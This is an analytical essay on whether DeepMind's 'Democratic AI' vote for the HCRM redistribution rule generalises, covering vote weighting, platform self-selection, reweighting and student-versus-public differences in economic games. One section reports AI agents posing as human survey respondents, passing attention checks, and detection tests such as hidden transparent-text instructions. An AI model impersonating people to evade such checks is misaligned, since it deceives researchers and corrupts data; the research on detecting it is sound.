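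Blackmun gives two examples of averages that hide this kind of difference. In one study of American civil trials, judges and juries disagreed in 22 per cent of cases, even though judges would have found for the plaintiff in 57 per cent and juries did so in 59 per cent. Another study found that cutting juries from 12 to six members did not change the average damages they awarded, but awards varied more among the smaller juries, with a standard deviation of about $58,000 instead of $25,000. Other court rules had changed at the same time, so jury size may not explain the whole difference.

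### Three votes out of four

In the unequal conditions, each group of four had one head player and three less well-off tail players, so the less well-off held 75 per cent of the votes however the researchers recruited. The same ratio applied in training, because the system's score was the sum of all four virtual players' votes. Koster and colleagues explain that they chose endowments to resemble plausible income distributions, in which the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. This justifies giving tail players a majority, but it does not determine how large the majority should be. The share might be 60 or 70 per cent if "disadvantaged" means earning less than the average income, or 95 per cent if it means not being rich.

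The effect of this choice depends on how differently head and tail players voted. Koster and colleagues plot the two sets of votes separately, but the preprint's table of vote counts combines them, so the following figures are invented. Both columns reproduce the 51 per cent that HCRM won against the liberal egalitarian rule in unequal groups.

| Disadvantaged share of voters | If 55% of tail and 39% of head players choose HCRM | If 47% of tail and 63% of head players choose HCRM |
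|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| 75%, as in the experiment | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 90% | 53.4% | 48.6% |

The calculation multiplies each group's support by its share of the electorate and adds the results. For an evenly split electorate in the first column, this gives 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 39 = 47. HCRM loses in the first case when half the voters are disadvantaged, and in the second when 90 per cent are. Both cases are consistent with the same published total, so we cannot tell from the total alone which way the result would move.

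Head players' votes are also less certain than tail players' votes. The unequal groups in this contest had 349 head players and 1,047 tail players, so the margin of error for head players is about 5 points. Their votes need no correction for grouping, since each group had only one head player.

Reweighting changes how much each player's vote counts, but the votes still come from the original game. People would have played differently in a group with two head players and two tail players. In a (10, 2, 2, 2) group, a head player who withholds his coins limits the fund to 9.6. In a (10, 10, 2, 2) group, the other three players could still raise the fund to 22.4 if one head player withheld everything. Each head player has less power to punish a rule he dislikes, so a rule that takes more from the rich might work better. A system trained in this game would also have to win over more head players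 and might arrive at a different rule. Testing these possibilities would take a new experiment.

### What a random sample of opinions would guarantee

So far the calculation has covered one question with two answers. An AI system that acts on people's preferences may have to settle thousands of questions, and nobody can ask everyone about all of them. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) works out what a sample can guarantee in that case. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It usually assumes that all the preferences are known, but Qiu assumes that only a sample of them is.

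The sample consists of pairs of one person and one issue. For each pair, you draw an issue at random, with more important issues having a higher chance, then draw a random member of the population and record what that person prefers on that issue. A procedure then uses the pairs to choose a complete set of answers, one for each issue. It can only choose from a limited list of candidate sets, because some combinations of answers may be impossible. For example, a government can't build a road and a park on the same plot, and a language model can't learn every conceivable pattern of behaviour.

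Suppose every issue is a yes-or-no question. A candidate's score in the sample is the fraction of pairs in which its answer matches the person's. Its score in the population is the fraction that would match if you could ask everybody about everything, with important issues counting for more. Qiu's main result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two scores differ by no more than ε for every candidate on the list, provided the number of pairs n satisfies

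n ≥ (c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the list is. It is the largest number of issues on which the list offers every possible combination of answers. With ten issues and all 1,024 combinations available, V is 10. If the only candidates are "yes to everything" and "no to everything", V is 1, however many issues there are. A more flexible list needs a larger sample because it is more likely to contain a candidate that suits the people sampled but hardly anyone else, and choosing that candidate would be overfitting.

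The candidate with the most support in the sample is therefore nearly as good a choice as the population's favourite. The sample may overstate the winner's support by up to ε and understate the favourite's by up to ε, so the winner's support in the population is at most 2ε below the favourite's. If ε is 2 percentage points, the gap is at most 4 points.

This formula is a useful guide to scale. Halving the permitted error takes slightly more than four times as many pairs, and doubling V takes slightly more than twice as many. But c is an unspecified constant, so you can't calculate an error from 1,744 votes. For a single choice between two rules, the ordinary confidence interval is more informative.

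The guarantee also concerns average agreement, which doesn't show whether the same people lose each time. If the chosen answers match 60 per cent of people on every issue, the other 40 per cent could be different people each time or the same people every time. Both cases get the same score, and they can't be distinguished using pairs that each record one person's view on one issue. Qiu does show that no group smaller than half the population can dictate the outcome, but this doesn't prevent a majority from outvoting the same minority on every issue.

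With three or more possible answers, more data does not solve every problem. Under Arrow's theorem, no voting method can then meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. One of these conditions is that the choice between A and B should not depend on what people think of C. Qiu proves a version of the theorem that holds even with a perfectly random sample of any size.

This conflict does not arise in the DeepMind votes, because they were between only two rules. But the votes depart from Qiu's assumptions in three ways. The pairs should be independent, but four people judged the same game. The issues should appear in proportion to their importance, but the researchers decided how many groups played with each set of endowments, and no one has established how much each set matters. Most seriously, everyone in the population should have the same chance of selection, but only people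 who used two websites and accepted the task could vote.

The mathematics still works for volunteers, except that the population it describes is the one they came from.

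## How far could self-selection onto online platforms shift the result?

The participants in the DeepMind experiments reached the dataset through a series of mostly voluntary steps, rather than being drawn from a list of British and American adults. Every step loses people who might have voted differently from those who remain.

### From the population to the dataset

The claim that "humans" prefer HCRM covers a retired bus driver in Leeds, but she could take part only if she had internet access, because the game existed only online. Researchers who want to include people who are offline have to reach them another way. In a May 2026 survey for Pew Research Center (2026), an American research organisation, 286 of the 9,750 respondents answered by telephone.

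She must then join a website that pays for small tasks. That takes some confidence with computers, spare time and an interest in earning a few pounds, and a surgeon and a minicab driver may differ in these. She also has to log in while the task is open and agree to spend 20 to 30 minutes with three strangers for at most £8. Someone who dislikes group games may skip it.

Finally, she has to get through 34 rounds without timing out twice. If all players were equally likely to drop out, and did so independently, the dropouts in 48 per cent of the pilot games imply that each player had about a 15 per cent chance of dropping out. A player who stayed to the end would then still have a 39 per cent chance of losing at least one partner, and in the final tests she would have lost her own vote as a result.

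Some of these losses, such as those caused by a faulty router, are harmless because they are unrelated to players' views on redistribution. But a head player whom HCRM pays almost nothing has a reason to leave before the vote, and if he does, the analysis loses a vote that would probably have gone against HCRM. The rival rules could also lead players to leave, so the direction of this error is unknown.

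### How uneven would participation have to be?

Suppose the population is evenly split between supporters, who would vote for HCRM after playing, and opponents, who would vote for the liberal egalitarian rule. If supporters are only 1.2 times as likely as opponents to end up in the dataset (12 in every 100,000 rather than 10), HCRM gets 12 of every 22 votes, or 54.5 per cent, which is the result Koster and colleagues reported.

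More generally, if HCRM's supporters are k times as likely to take part and the population is evenly split, HCRM's share of the sample is k/(1 + k). HCRM received 951 votes to 793, which is odds of 1.2 to 1. Dividing these odds by k gives the odds in the population.

| Rival rule | HCRM's share | k that would produce it from an even split | Population share if k = 1.1 | k = 1.2 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
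|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 1.20 | 52.2% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 1.55 | 58.5% | 56.4% | 50.8% | 43.7% |
| Strict egalitarian | 66.1% | 1.95 | 63.9% | 61.9% | 56.5% | 49.4% |

A ratio of 1.2 is easy to reach because small advantages at each step multiply. If supporters were 4 per cent more likely than opponents to get through each of five steps (having internet access, joining, seeing the task, accepting it and finishing), the overall ratio would be 1.04⁵, or 1.22. A ratio of 1.95 would require an advantage of about 14 per cent at every step.

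In the *Literary Digest* poll, Landon's supporters were about 1.7 times as likely as Roosevelt's to return their ballots, by Lusinchi's estimate. Selection that strong would be enough to explain HCRM's wins over the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules, but not its win over strict egalitarian sharing. The comparison is pessimistic, though, because people who received a ballot knew whom they favoured when they decided whether to return it, whereas nobody who accepted DeepMind's task had heard of HCRM. Selection could only affect the result indirectly, through a trait such as patience or a dislike of free riders that influences both who does paid tasks and how they vote.

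Self-selection could also have worked against HCRM. If opponents were 1.2 times as likely as supporters to take part, HCRM's true support against the liberal egalitarian rule would be 59 per cent.

Preferences arose partly from play, but the calculation treats support for HCRM as a fixed trait that people bring with them. The retired bus driver has no view on HCRM until she has played ten rounds under it, and her view then depends on what her three partners contributed. Selection therefore affects both who votes and the games they vote on. If platform users contribute more readily than other people, a participant with typical tastes will still have played in an unusual group. The ratio of 1.2 gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't show how far the vote would move if the whole population played.

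### Why the votes cannot reveal the error

The equation that Bradley and colleagues applied to vaccination surveys, error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ, comes from Meng (2018), *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. ρ is again the correlation between taking part and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. In a population of ten, for example, five people support HCRM and five oppose it. If three supporters and one opponent take part, the sample puts support at 75 per cent, an error of 25 points.

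Each person gets a 1 or 0 for taking part and another 1 or 0 for supporting HCRM. The covariance of the two is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Dividing by the participation rate, 0.4, gives the error, 0.25. The equation rewrites this covariance as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Here ρ is 0.41, the square root is 1.22 and σ is 0.5, and their product is again 0.25.

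Since this is algebra, it holds for every sample, random or not, provided people's answers are recorded correctly. Random selection keeps ρ close to zero, but volunteering doesn't ensure this. Meng points out that the sample itself contains no direct information about ρ, because everyone in it took part and there is nobody to compare them with. The 1,744 votes alone therefore can't show whether non-participants would have voted the same way.

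Meng compared a large survey conducted before the 2016 American presidential election with the official result, and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between being a Trump voter and reporting it in the survey. If 1 per cent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had answered with that correlation, their answers would have been only about as accurate as those of 400 people chosen at random. In an evenly split electorate, the error would be 2.5 points, the same as if Trump's supporters were about 10 per cent less likely than his opponents to take part. The usual 95 per cent interval for 2.3 million answers would extend only 0.06 points either side of the wrong figure, so it would exclude the true result.

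His figure of 0.005 is too large for the DeepMind votes. With 1,744 participants from a population of 250 million, it would produce an error of 95 points, but the error cannot exceed 50 points when the population is evenly split. The correlation in such a small sample cannot exceed about 0.0026, even if every participant is a supporter. A correlation of 0.00024 would be enough to produce HCRM's whole lead over the liberal egalitarian rule. The participation ratio is easier to interpret for small samples. If supporters are 1.2 times as likely as opponents to take part, an even split becomes 54.5 per cent support, whatever the size of the population.

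Vaccination surveys are useful for studying this kind of error because their estimates can be checked against government counts of doses. Overestimates like those Bradley and colleagues found in the United States also occurred in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys conducted there between May and September 2021. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, overestimated first doses among adults by 37 per cent on average, even after weighting. The smaller one, with about 2,700, was off by 14 per cent.

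*Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked the vaccination rates estimated by 34 German surveys of people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points. Most of the surveys overestimated the rate, but seven of the eight that began before July 2021 underestimated it. A correction based on those early surveys would have made many of the later estimates less accurate.

We can't infer the size of the error in the DeepMind votes from these errors. Someone who cares about public health may be keener both to get vaccinated and to answer a survey about it, and it's harder to think of a similar link between joining a task website and liking HCRM. But nobody can check the DeepMind votes, because there is no official count of how people in Britain and America would vote after playing the game.

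### What reweighting could and could not repair

When researchers know which groups are underrepresented in their sample, they can use post-stratification, which gives each group the weight it has in the population. In a hypothetical example, half the population is under 45, but three-quarters of the participants are, and the age groups vote differently. Post-stratification would make the votes of participants under 45 count for half the total instead of three-quarters.

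| | Under 45 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 50% | 50% |
| Share of participants | 75% | 25% |
| Participants' support for HCRM | 59% | 41% |
| Weight of each vote | 0.67 | 2 |

Without weights, HCRM gets 0.75 × 59 + 0.25 × 41 = 54.5 per cent. With them, it gets 0.5 × 59 + 0.5 × 41 = 50 per cent, and its lead disappears. Weighting also reduces precision. Because some votes now count for much more than others, 1,744 weighted votes provide about as much information as 1,308 unweighted ones.

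The correction assumes that, within each group, participants resemble non-participants. For example, it treats 70-year-olds who do paid tasks online as representative of 70-year-olds who have never heard of such websites. If only 31 per cent of the older non-participants would support HCRM, its true support would be about 45 per cent, rather than the weighted figure of 50. Researchers can correct for more characteristics, as the Facebook vaccination survey should perhaps have done with education, but only if they have measured them in the sample and know their distribution in the population.

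Another advantage of recruiting a panel at random is that researchers can weight members by their probability of recruitment. Pew Research Center (2026) starts with this weight and then adjusts for the people who didn't respond. Researchers can't calculate such a weight for users of a task website, because nobody knows the probability that a particular person will sign up.

None of this is possible for Democratic AI, because Koster and colleagues recorded no personal information. A census could supply the population shares in the table's first row, and the websites might be able to describe their members in general, but how each group voted would still be unknown. Correcting the rule itself would also have required weighting before training, because the virtual players learned from the unweighted behaviour of pilot participants.

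### How accurate are panels of volunteers?

Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* tested three opt-in panels, which anyone can join, against three probability-based panels, which recruit their members from random samples of addresses or telephone numbers. In June and July 2021, 29,937 American adults across the six panels answered the same questionnaire. On average, the opt-in samples' errors were about twice as large. Each sample had a target of 5,000 people to keep chance error small, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

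Older reviews by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, are less uniform. *The Accuracy of Measurements* quotes a 2010 task force that found samples of this kind generally less accurate, and a 2013 one that found they had often done well in election polling, with less clear evidence elsewhere. Election pollsters can check their methods against results every few years. The association has also warned against attaching a margin of error to an opt-in sample, and Langer (2026) reminded its members of this in *Opt-in Online Research*. The warning also applies to HCRM's 54.5 per cent. The interval of 52.2 to 56.9 describes chance error, so it is misleading as a statement about the British or American public.

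Probability panels also depend on volunteers, because people can refuse a random invitation. In Pew's survey of May 2026, 87 per cent of the panel members contacted responded, but the response rate was 3 per cent after accounting for everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since left it. A rate that low leaves plenty of room for the kind of selection that made the *Literary Digest* poll wrong.

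Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. They work for Verasight, a company that sells both kinds of survey. They are right that the theory of random sampling guarantees little at a response rate of 3 per cent. The case for probability panels now depends on comparisons like Pew's, and Pew's data are five years old.

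The opt-in samples in these comparisons differ a lot from DeepMind's. They came from companies that supply survey samples, and their members answered questions rather than playing a game. A twofold difference in average error can't be converted into a correction for HCRM's vote.

### When the participant may not be a person

This section has so far assumed that participants are real people living where they claim to live, which is not certain. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes work by a researcher named Litman, who found people buying and selling worker identification numbers for Amazon Mechanical Turk, one of the two websites DeepMind used. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. Researchers usually screen for bogus respondents with trap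 questions that a careful reader would get right, but Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) finds that many of these questions miss bogus respondents and flag honest ones who were confused.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the problem harder. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completed surveys by itself and passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks.

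*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) examines how common such agents are. The researchers gave 12 detection tests to 211 people whom they watched in person, to several AI agents, and to people recruited through seven online platforms. They kept the five tests that nearly all the people watched in person passed and many of the agents failed. One checks for unnaturally fast or steady typing, and another hides an instruction in transparent text that only a machine would read.

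| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Respondents from Prolific, the other website DeepMind used, did not do reliably worse than the people tested in person. The samples were small, at about 100 people from most platforms, and a human who pastes in an answer can also fail. Still, respondents who failed rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical, on average, than those who passed (2.47 against 1.04). Removing those who failed eliminated most of the difference between Mechanical Turk respondents and the people tested in person.

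The platforms argue that the threat is exaggerated. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that checks devices and tracks behaviour across studies. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

Prolific also funded *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 13 companies. The study flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 of them, and around 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The flagged answers were so poor that the researchers suspected old-fashioned scripted bots. Westwood replied that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome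 and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says the company verifies identities and monitors every question for non-human behaviour, but he accepts that agents will keep improving.

The two studies disagree about the overall rate, but both find Mechanical Turk much worse than Prolific. The split of DeepMind's participants between the two platforms therefore matters, but the published paper doesn't report it. Chatbot agents could not have cast any of the votes, since the paper came out in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but scripted bots and people with bought accounts could have. If they voted at random, they would have pulled HCRM's share towards 50 per cent and made its lead look smaller than it was.

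If the experiment were repeated today, some of the voters might be AI agents, and copies of the same model may all vote the same way. If human voters were evenly split and every agent chose HCRM, agents making up only 9 per cent of voters would give HCRM 54.5 per cent of the vote. Five of the seven platforms had failure rates above 9 per cent, although unanimous agents are the worst case and not every failure comes from an agent.

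The cost of running an agent offers some protection. The only agent that passed every test it attempted came from an expert who knew the tests in advance, and it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. A game that pays up to £8 weakens this deterrent, though automating its 34 rounds might also cost more.

Agents would do more damage in a group game than in a survey. If 6 per cent of players were agents, 22 per cent of groups of four would contain at least one, and the people in those groups would vote on games that an agent had helped to shape. Virtual players trained on such games would learn cooperation partly from agents.

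Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45 per cent of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. This finding has less bearing on a game about contributing to a shared fund, because choosing a number of coins gives participants less reason to copy or paste. But the researchers also warn that people who suspect their partner of using an AI system, or of being one, may change how much they cooperate or trust. That suspicion could change the game's result even if all four players were human.

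## Do volunteers share other people's views of fairness and cooperation?

Self-selection changes the result of a vote only if the people who stay away would have voted differently. The size of the change depends on how badly the sample misses a group and on how differently that group votes:

error = (group's share of participants − its share of the population) × (support inside the group − support outside it)

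If retired people make up 2 per cent of participants but 18 per cent of the population, and their support for HCRM is 10 points lower than everyone else's, the vote overstates the population's support for HCRM by 1.6 points.

In *Testing the Waters*, Snowberg and Yariv (2021) gave the same paid survey to nearly all the undergraduates at one university, a representative sample of Americans, and workers on Mechanical Turk. The paper's online appendix compares the make-up of the last two groups. The final column below uses the formula to calculate how differently each kind of person would have to vote to account for HCRM's whole lead over the liberal egalitarian rule (4.5 points above an even split).

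| Characteristic | Representative sample | Mechanical Turk | Difference in support needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over | 31% | 7% | 19 points |
| Income under $30,000 | 31% | 48% | 26 points |
| Retired | 18% | 2% | 28 points |
| No education beyond high school | 20% | 10% | 45 points |

The rows can't simply be added up because they overlap, since many retired people are over 55. Mechanical Turk's American workers are also only a rough stand-in for DeepMind's participants, some of whom were British or came from Prolific. The "representative" sample puts the share of American adults with no schooling beyond high school at 20 per cent, but Bradley and colleagues, in their work on vaccination surveys, put it at 39. With the higher figure, a difference of 16 points between the less and more educated would be enough.

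Nobody has measured how support for HCRM varies with age or education. But economists have compared how different kinds of people behave in simpler games about sharing and cooperating, and the differences are sometimes larger than these.

### Students and everyone else

Most of the comparisons involve students, because economists usually experiment on them. Belot, Duch and Miller (2015), in *A comprehensive comparison of students and non-students in classic experimental games*, invited 63 students and 65 non-students to a laboratory in Oxford. They found the non-students by emailing university staff, contacting shops and advertising in local newspapers and pubs.

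In the dictator game, one player has £10 and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In the trust game, a sender either keeps £10 or passes it all on. If the sender passes it on, the researchers triple it, and the receiver either keeps the £30 or returns half. The participants also played a public goods game much like the practice rounds in the DeepMind experiments. It had four players and ten rounds, and every token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to each player. The main difference was that everyone started each round with 20 tokens instead of 2 to 10 coins.

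| | Students | Non-students |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: gave nothing | 57% | 17% |
| Dictator game: average gift | £1.60 | £3.50 |
| Trust game: sender passed on the £10 | 35% | 82% |
| Trust game: receiver returned half | 56% | 87% |
| Public goods, round 1: contributed nothing | 24% | 9% |
| Public goods, round 10: contributed nothing | 52% | 29% |
| Public goods, round 1: average contribution | 9.9 | 11.1 |
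| Public goods, round 10: average contribution | 4.8 | 5.4 |

The students were much less generous and trusting than the non-students, but their average contributions in the public goods game did not differ significantly. More students gave nothing, while those who did contribute gave about 13 tokens in the first round, compared with about 12 for non-students. HCRM would treat students and non-students differently despite their similar averages, because it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. If players formed groups of four at random, 67 per cent of the student groups would include at least one person who gave nothing in the first round, compared with 31 per cent of the non-student groups.

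Belot and colleagues report that the differences in games about other people's welfare persist after allowing for cognitive ability, age and gender. This holds for the dictator and trust games, but in the public goods game, allowing for cognitive ability shrinks the gap in first-round free riding from 15 points to 10, which is no longer statistically significant. With 128 people, it is hard to tell whether the gap really shrank or the estimate became too imprecise. Belot and colleagues also point out that neither group represents the population.

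*Social Preferences in the Lab* (Cappelen, Nygaard and colleagues, 2011) compared 239 students with 136 people living near the researchers' business school in Norway, in an area whose residents resemble Norwegians in general in age, gender, employment and income. The researchers invited residents by letter, and about 30 per cent of those invited came. Participants could share 500 or 1,000 kroner, roughly $75 or $150, in a dictator game. Students most often kept everything, while residents most often split the money equally. On average, residents gave away 52 per cent more than students.

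Reweighting the student sample by gender would have closed very little of the gap between students and residents, because students of each sex gave less than residents of the same sex. Male students gave away 22.6 per cent of the money and female students 32.2 per cent, which averages 27.4 per cent if the sexes are weighted equally. The same calculation for the residents gives 41 per cent.

Students are sometimes more generous than other people. In the Norwegian trust game, women studying subjects other than economics returned slightly more than female residents did (27.4 per cent against 25.9). Belot and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Carpenter and others in which workers gave more than students in the dictator game, but students made more generous offers in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. A correction factor from one game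 may therefore adjust results in the wrong direction in another.

### People who volunteer and people who decline

DeepMind's participants were volunteers, though not necessarily students. To find out whether people who volunteer tend to have particular preferences, researchers need information about those who declined. Two groups of economists obtained this at universities.

Cleave, Nikiforakis and Slonim (2010), in *Is There Selection Bias in Laboratory Experiments?*, ran a short experiment in economics tutorials at the University of Melbourne. Almost everyone present took part, a total of 1,173 students. Some played a trust game in which the sender could pass on $0, $10 or $20, and others chose between lotteries of varying risk. The researchers separately invited all of them to a later laboratory experiment. Of those invited, 74 per cent expressed an interest, 24 per cent registered and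 12 per cent turned up.

The students who came to the laboratory had returned 22.8 per cent of the money they received in the tutorial's trust game, compared with 25.9 per cent for the whole class, a difference that chance could easily explain. They had also sent less money, an average of $6.13 compared with $8.13, and chance is a less convincing explanation for that difference (p = 0.02). Nearly 16 per cent of the students who had sent nothing came to the laboratory, compared with fewer than 9 per cent of those who had sent something.

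Cleave and colleagues report no selection bias in social preferences. They give more weight to the money returned than to the money sent, because the amount sent also depends on the sender's attitude to risk and expectations of the receiver. This is sensible for measuring generosity, but players in the DeepMind games also had to guess what others would do before they contributed, so the amount sent may be the more relevant measure here. If the pilot players were unusually wary of strangers, the virtual players would have learned to be wary too.

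Even so, the effect on the vote could be modest. Suppose 40 per cent of the population are wary, and wary people are 1.8 times as likely as others to take part, about the ratio in Melbourne. They would then make up 55 per cent of participants. If the population were evenly split between HCRM and the liberal egalitarian rule, wary people's support for HCRM would have to be about 31 points higher than other people's to produce its lead in the vote.

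Falk, Meier and Zehnder (2011), in *Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences?*, studied a donation decision that every student at the University of Zurich had to make. When registering, students could give 5 Swiss francs to a fund for foreign students, 7 to a fund for needy students, both or neither. Of 16,666 undergraduates, 11 per cent later took part in at least one economics experiment. The participants' first donation averaged 8.45 francs, compared with 8.39 for those who never took part.

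The participants were, however, younger than non-participants and more likely to study law or medicine (43 per cent compared with 23 per cent). A sample can therefore differ from the population in age and field of study but still represent its generosity accurately. Donations are an imperfect measure of generosity, though. Among students who also played a dictator game, those who donated more tended to give more in the laboratory, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation 0.29).

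The Melbourne experiment gives another reason to be careful with reweighting. Women who came to the laboratory were less averse to risk than women who stayed away, while men who came were more averse than men who stayed away. In a sample with similar numbers of men and women, these errors roughly cancel. A researcher who gave women more weight to match a mostly female population would bring back some of the error.

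Both studies compare students who visit a campus laboratory with students who don't. Their results make it less likely that volunteering in general attracts especially selfish or generous people, but neither study compares people who join a task website with people who would never consider joining one.

### Compensation for the poor and penalties for free riders

HCRM compensates players who start with less and pays almost nothing to low contributors. None of the people in these studies voted on either feature, so we can only infer how they would have voted.

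The Norwegian results suggest that compensation could be at least as popular with the wider public as with the participants. Cappelen and colleagues treat giving in the dictator game as a sign of concern for equality, since the giver gains nothing and the total stays the same. If British and American online workers care less about equality than their fellow citizens, as Norwegian students did, HCRM might beat the libertarian rule, which compensates nobody, by a wider margin in a vote of the whole population. HCRM might do worse against strict egalitarian sharing, but it starts with a 16-point lead. The effect against the liberal egalitarian rule could go either way, because that rule also pays players according to the fraction they give.

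This inference could fail for two reasons. Online workers may not resemble students, and people may want to share a windfall equally but not a fund that some of them refused to contribute to. The representative Norwegians' choices suggest that such circumstances matter. In the trust game, where receivers respond to what a sender has done, the researchers found that a concern for reciprocity displaced the women's concern for equality.

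A second experiment by Falk and colleagues has more bearing on the penalty for free riders. They recruited 295 students and 1,001 people from a representative sample of Zurich's residents for a trust game by post. Senders and receivers each had 20 francs. Before learning what their own sender had done, receivers stated how much they would return for every possible transfer from 0 to 20 francs. Lines fitted to their answers give these averages:

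| Sender passed on | Students returned | Residents returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 francs | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 francs | 16.0 | 18.9 |
| 20 francs | 31.4 | 34.8 |

For each extra franc a sender passed on, students returned about 1.54 francs more and residents 1.60. The residents returned more at every level, even to senders who had kept all 20 of their francs. This suggests the public may be a little more forgiving than student volunteers. But both groups gave these senders less than a tenth of what they gave to those who passed on everything. So, at least in Zurich, student volunteers do not seem unusual in rewarding contributors and giving little to free riders.

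However, that supports the liberal egalitarian rule as much as HCRM, because both pay nothing, or almost nothing, to a player who gives nothing. They differ when a player gives a quarter or a third of her endowment. The liberal egalitarian rule pays her in proportion, while HCRM pays her almost nothing. The Zurich figures can't show whether people want such a cut-off, because a straight line would hide it and because receivers had more money to return when senders passed on more.

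The gap between students and residents almost disappeared when the researchers allowed for characteristics such as age, marriage and political views. Married and left-wing people returned more, for example. After these adjustments, students returned an estimated 0.1 francs less than residents, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.9 francs less to 1.7 francs more. This is encouraging for reweighting, and contrasts with the Norwegian results, where gender alone explained little. DeepMind did not ask about marriage or politics, although both are easy to ask about.

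### From two countries to "humans"

Britain and the United States contain about 5 per cent of the world's people, so even a perfect sample of both would be weak evidence about humans in general. Cappelen and colleagues cite experiments by Henrich and others in 15 small-scale societies with very different economies and cultures, which showed that people there also care about what others receive. This supports the idea that people are not purely selfish, but it doesn't show which of two redistribution rules they would choose.

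Differences within a country can be larger than differences between countries. In the Norwegian dictator game, 5 per cent of the men and 3 per cent of the women in the representative group kept everything. Belot and colleagues report that 8 per cent did so in a representative sample from Benin, while their Oxford groups were 40 percentage points apart. The games used different stakes and procedures, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to treat a country as a single type of voter.

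Recruiting in more countries would also introduce a problem. Cleave and colleagues point out that comparisons between populations usually assume that selection works the same way in each. If a task website attracts students in one country and unemployed factory workers in another, a difference between the two sets of votes may reflect the website's users more than the national cultures. If selection hides a real difference, the researchers may wrongly conclude that a rule is popular everywhere. A wider test of HCRM would therefore need comparable recruitment in each country.

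### When unusual participants give the right answer

Researchers have a good defence of convenience samples, because they usually assign people at random to two conditions and compare the results. If volunteers give 2 coins fewer than other people in both conditions, the difference between the conditions is still correct. Kessler and Vesterlund, whose argument Belot and colleagues discuss, go further, saying that for most laboratory studies only the direction of an effect needs to carry over to other people. An experimenter who wants to know whether punishment increases cooperation doesn't need students to cooperate as much as older adults do.

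The comparisons mostly support this. In Oxford, average contributions to the public goods game fell by about 51 per cent between the first and last rounds among both students and non-students. In Zurich, students and residents responded almost identically to each extra franc. Snowberg and Yariv find that students, online workers and the representative sample differ in their levels of behaviour, but that the correlations between behaviours are similar in all three groups. In an article by the American Economic Association, Snowberg says that the choice of participants matters when a researcher needs an exact value, such as people's discount rate (how much less they value money they have to wait for).

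*From the Field to the Lab* repeated a set of dictator games in a laboratory after an earlier study had run them with a representative sample. It also found the same general pattern in both groups, but when giving was costly or rewarding for the giver, a larger proportion of the laboratory participants followed their self-interest. The paper therefore supports the defence, but it also shows that the size of an effect can depend on who takes part.

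The defence works well for much of what Koster and colleagues learned about how people play. Contributions fell over time when everyone received an equal share of the fund, and they also fell in the Oxford game, in two quite different groups. They would be unlikely to rise in a representative sample of adults.

A vote between two redistribution rules also compares two conditions. Each participant played under both rules, so general stinginess can't easily explain HCRM's lead. But participants disagreed about which rule they preferred, so changing the mix of people can change the winner. The invented figures below show how a vote differs from an effect on contributions.

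| | Group A | Group B | Everyone, if A is 50% | Everyone, if A is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra coins contributed under rule X | +3 | +1 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| Votes for rule X over rule Y | 65% | 44% | 54.5% | 48.2% |

Rule X increases contributions in both groups, so it increases them in any mixture of the two. But it wins the vote only where group A makes up a large enough share of voters. Changing the mix cannot reverse a result that has the same direction in every group, but a narrow overall majority does not show that every group voted the same way.

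Random answers are less of a threat to the finding that voters prefer HCRM. Snowberg and Yariv find more noise in the choices of non-students, but noise would shrink HCRM's lead without reversing it. HCRM won 54.5 per cent of the vote, and if people choosing at random replaced a fifth of all voters, it would still win with 53.6 per cent.

Without personal information about the players, the closest available check is whether HCRM won among players in different circumstances. It won in all five endowment conditions, with at least 56 per cent of the vote against strict egalitarian sharing and at least 57.5 per cent against the libertarian rule. This consistency makes the replication defence more persuasive for these two contests, although being assigned a small endowment in a game is different from being poor.

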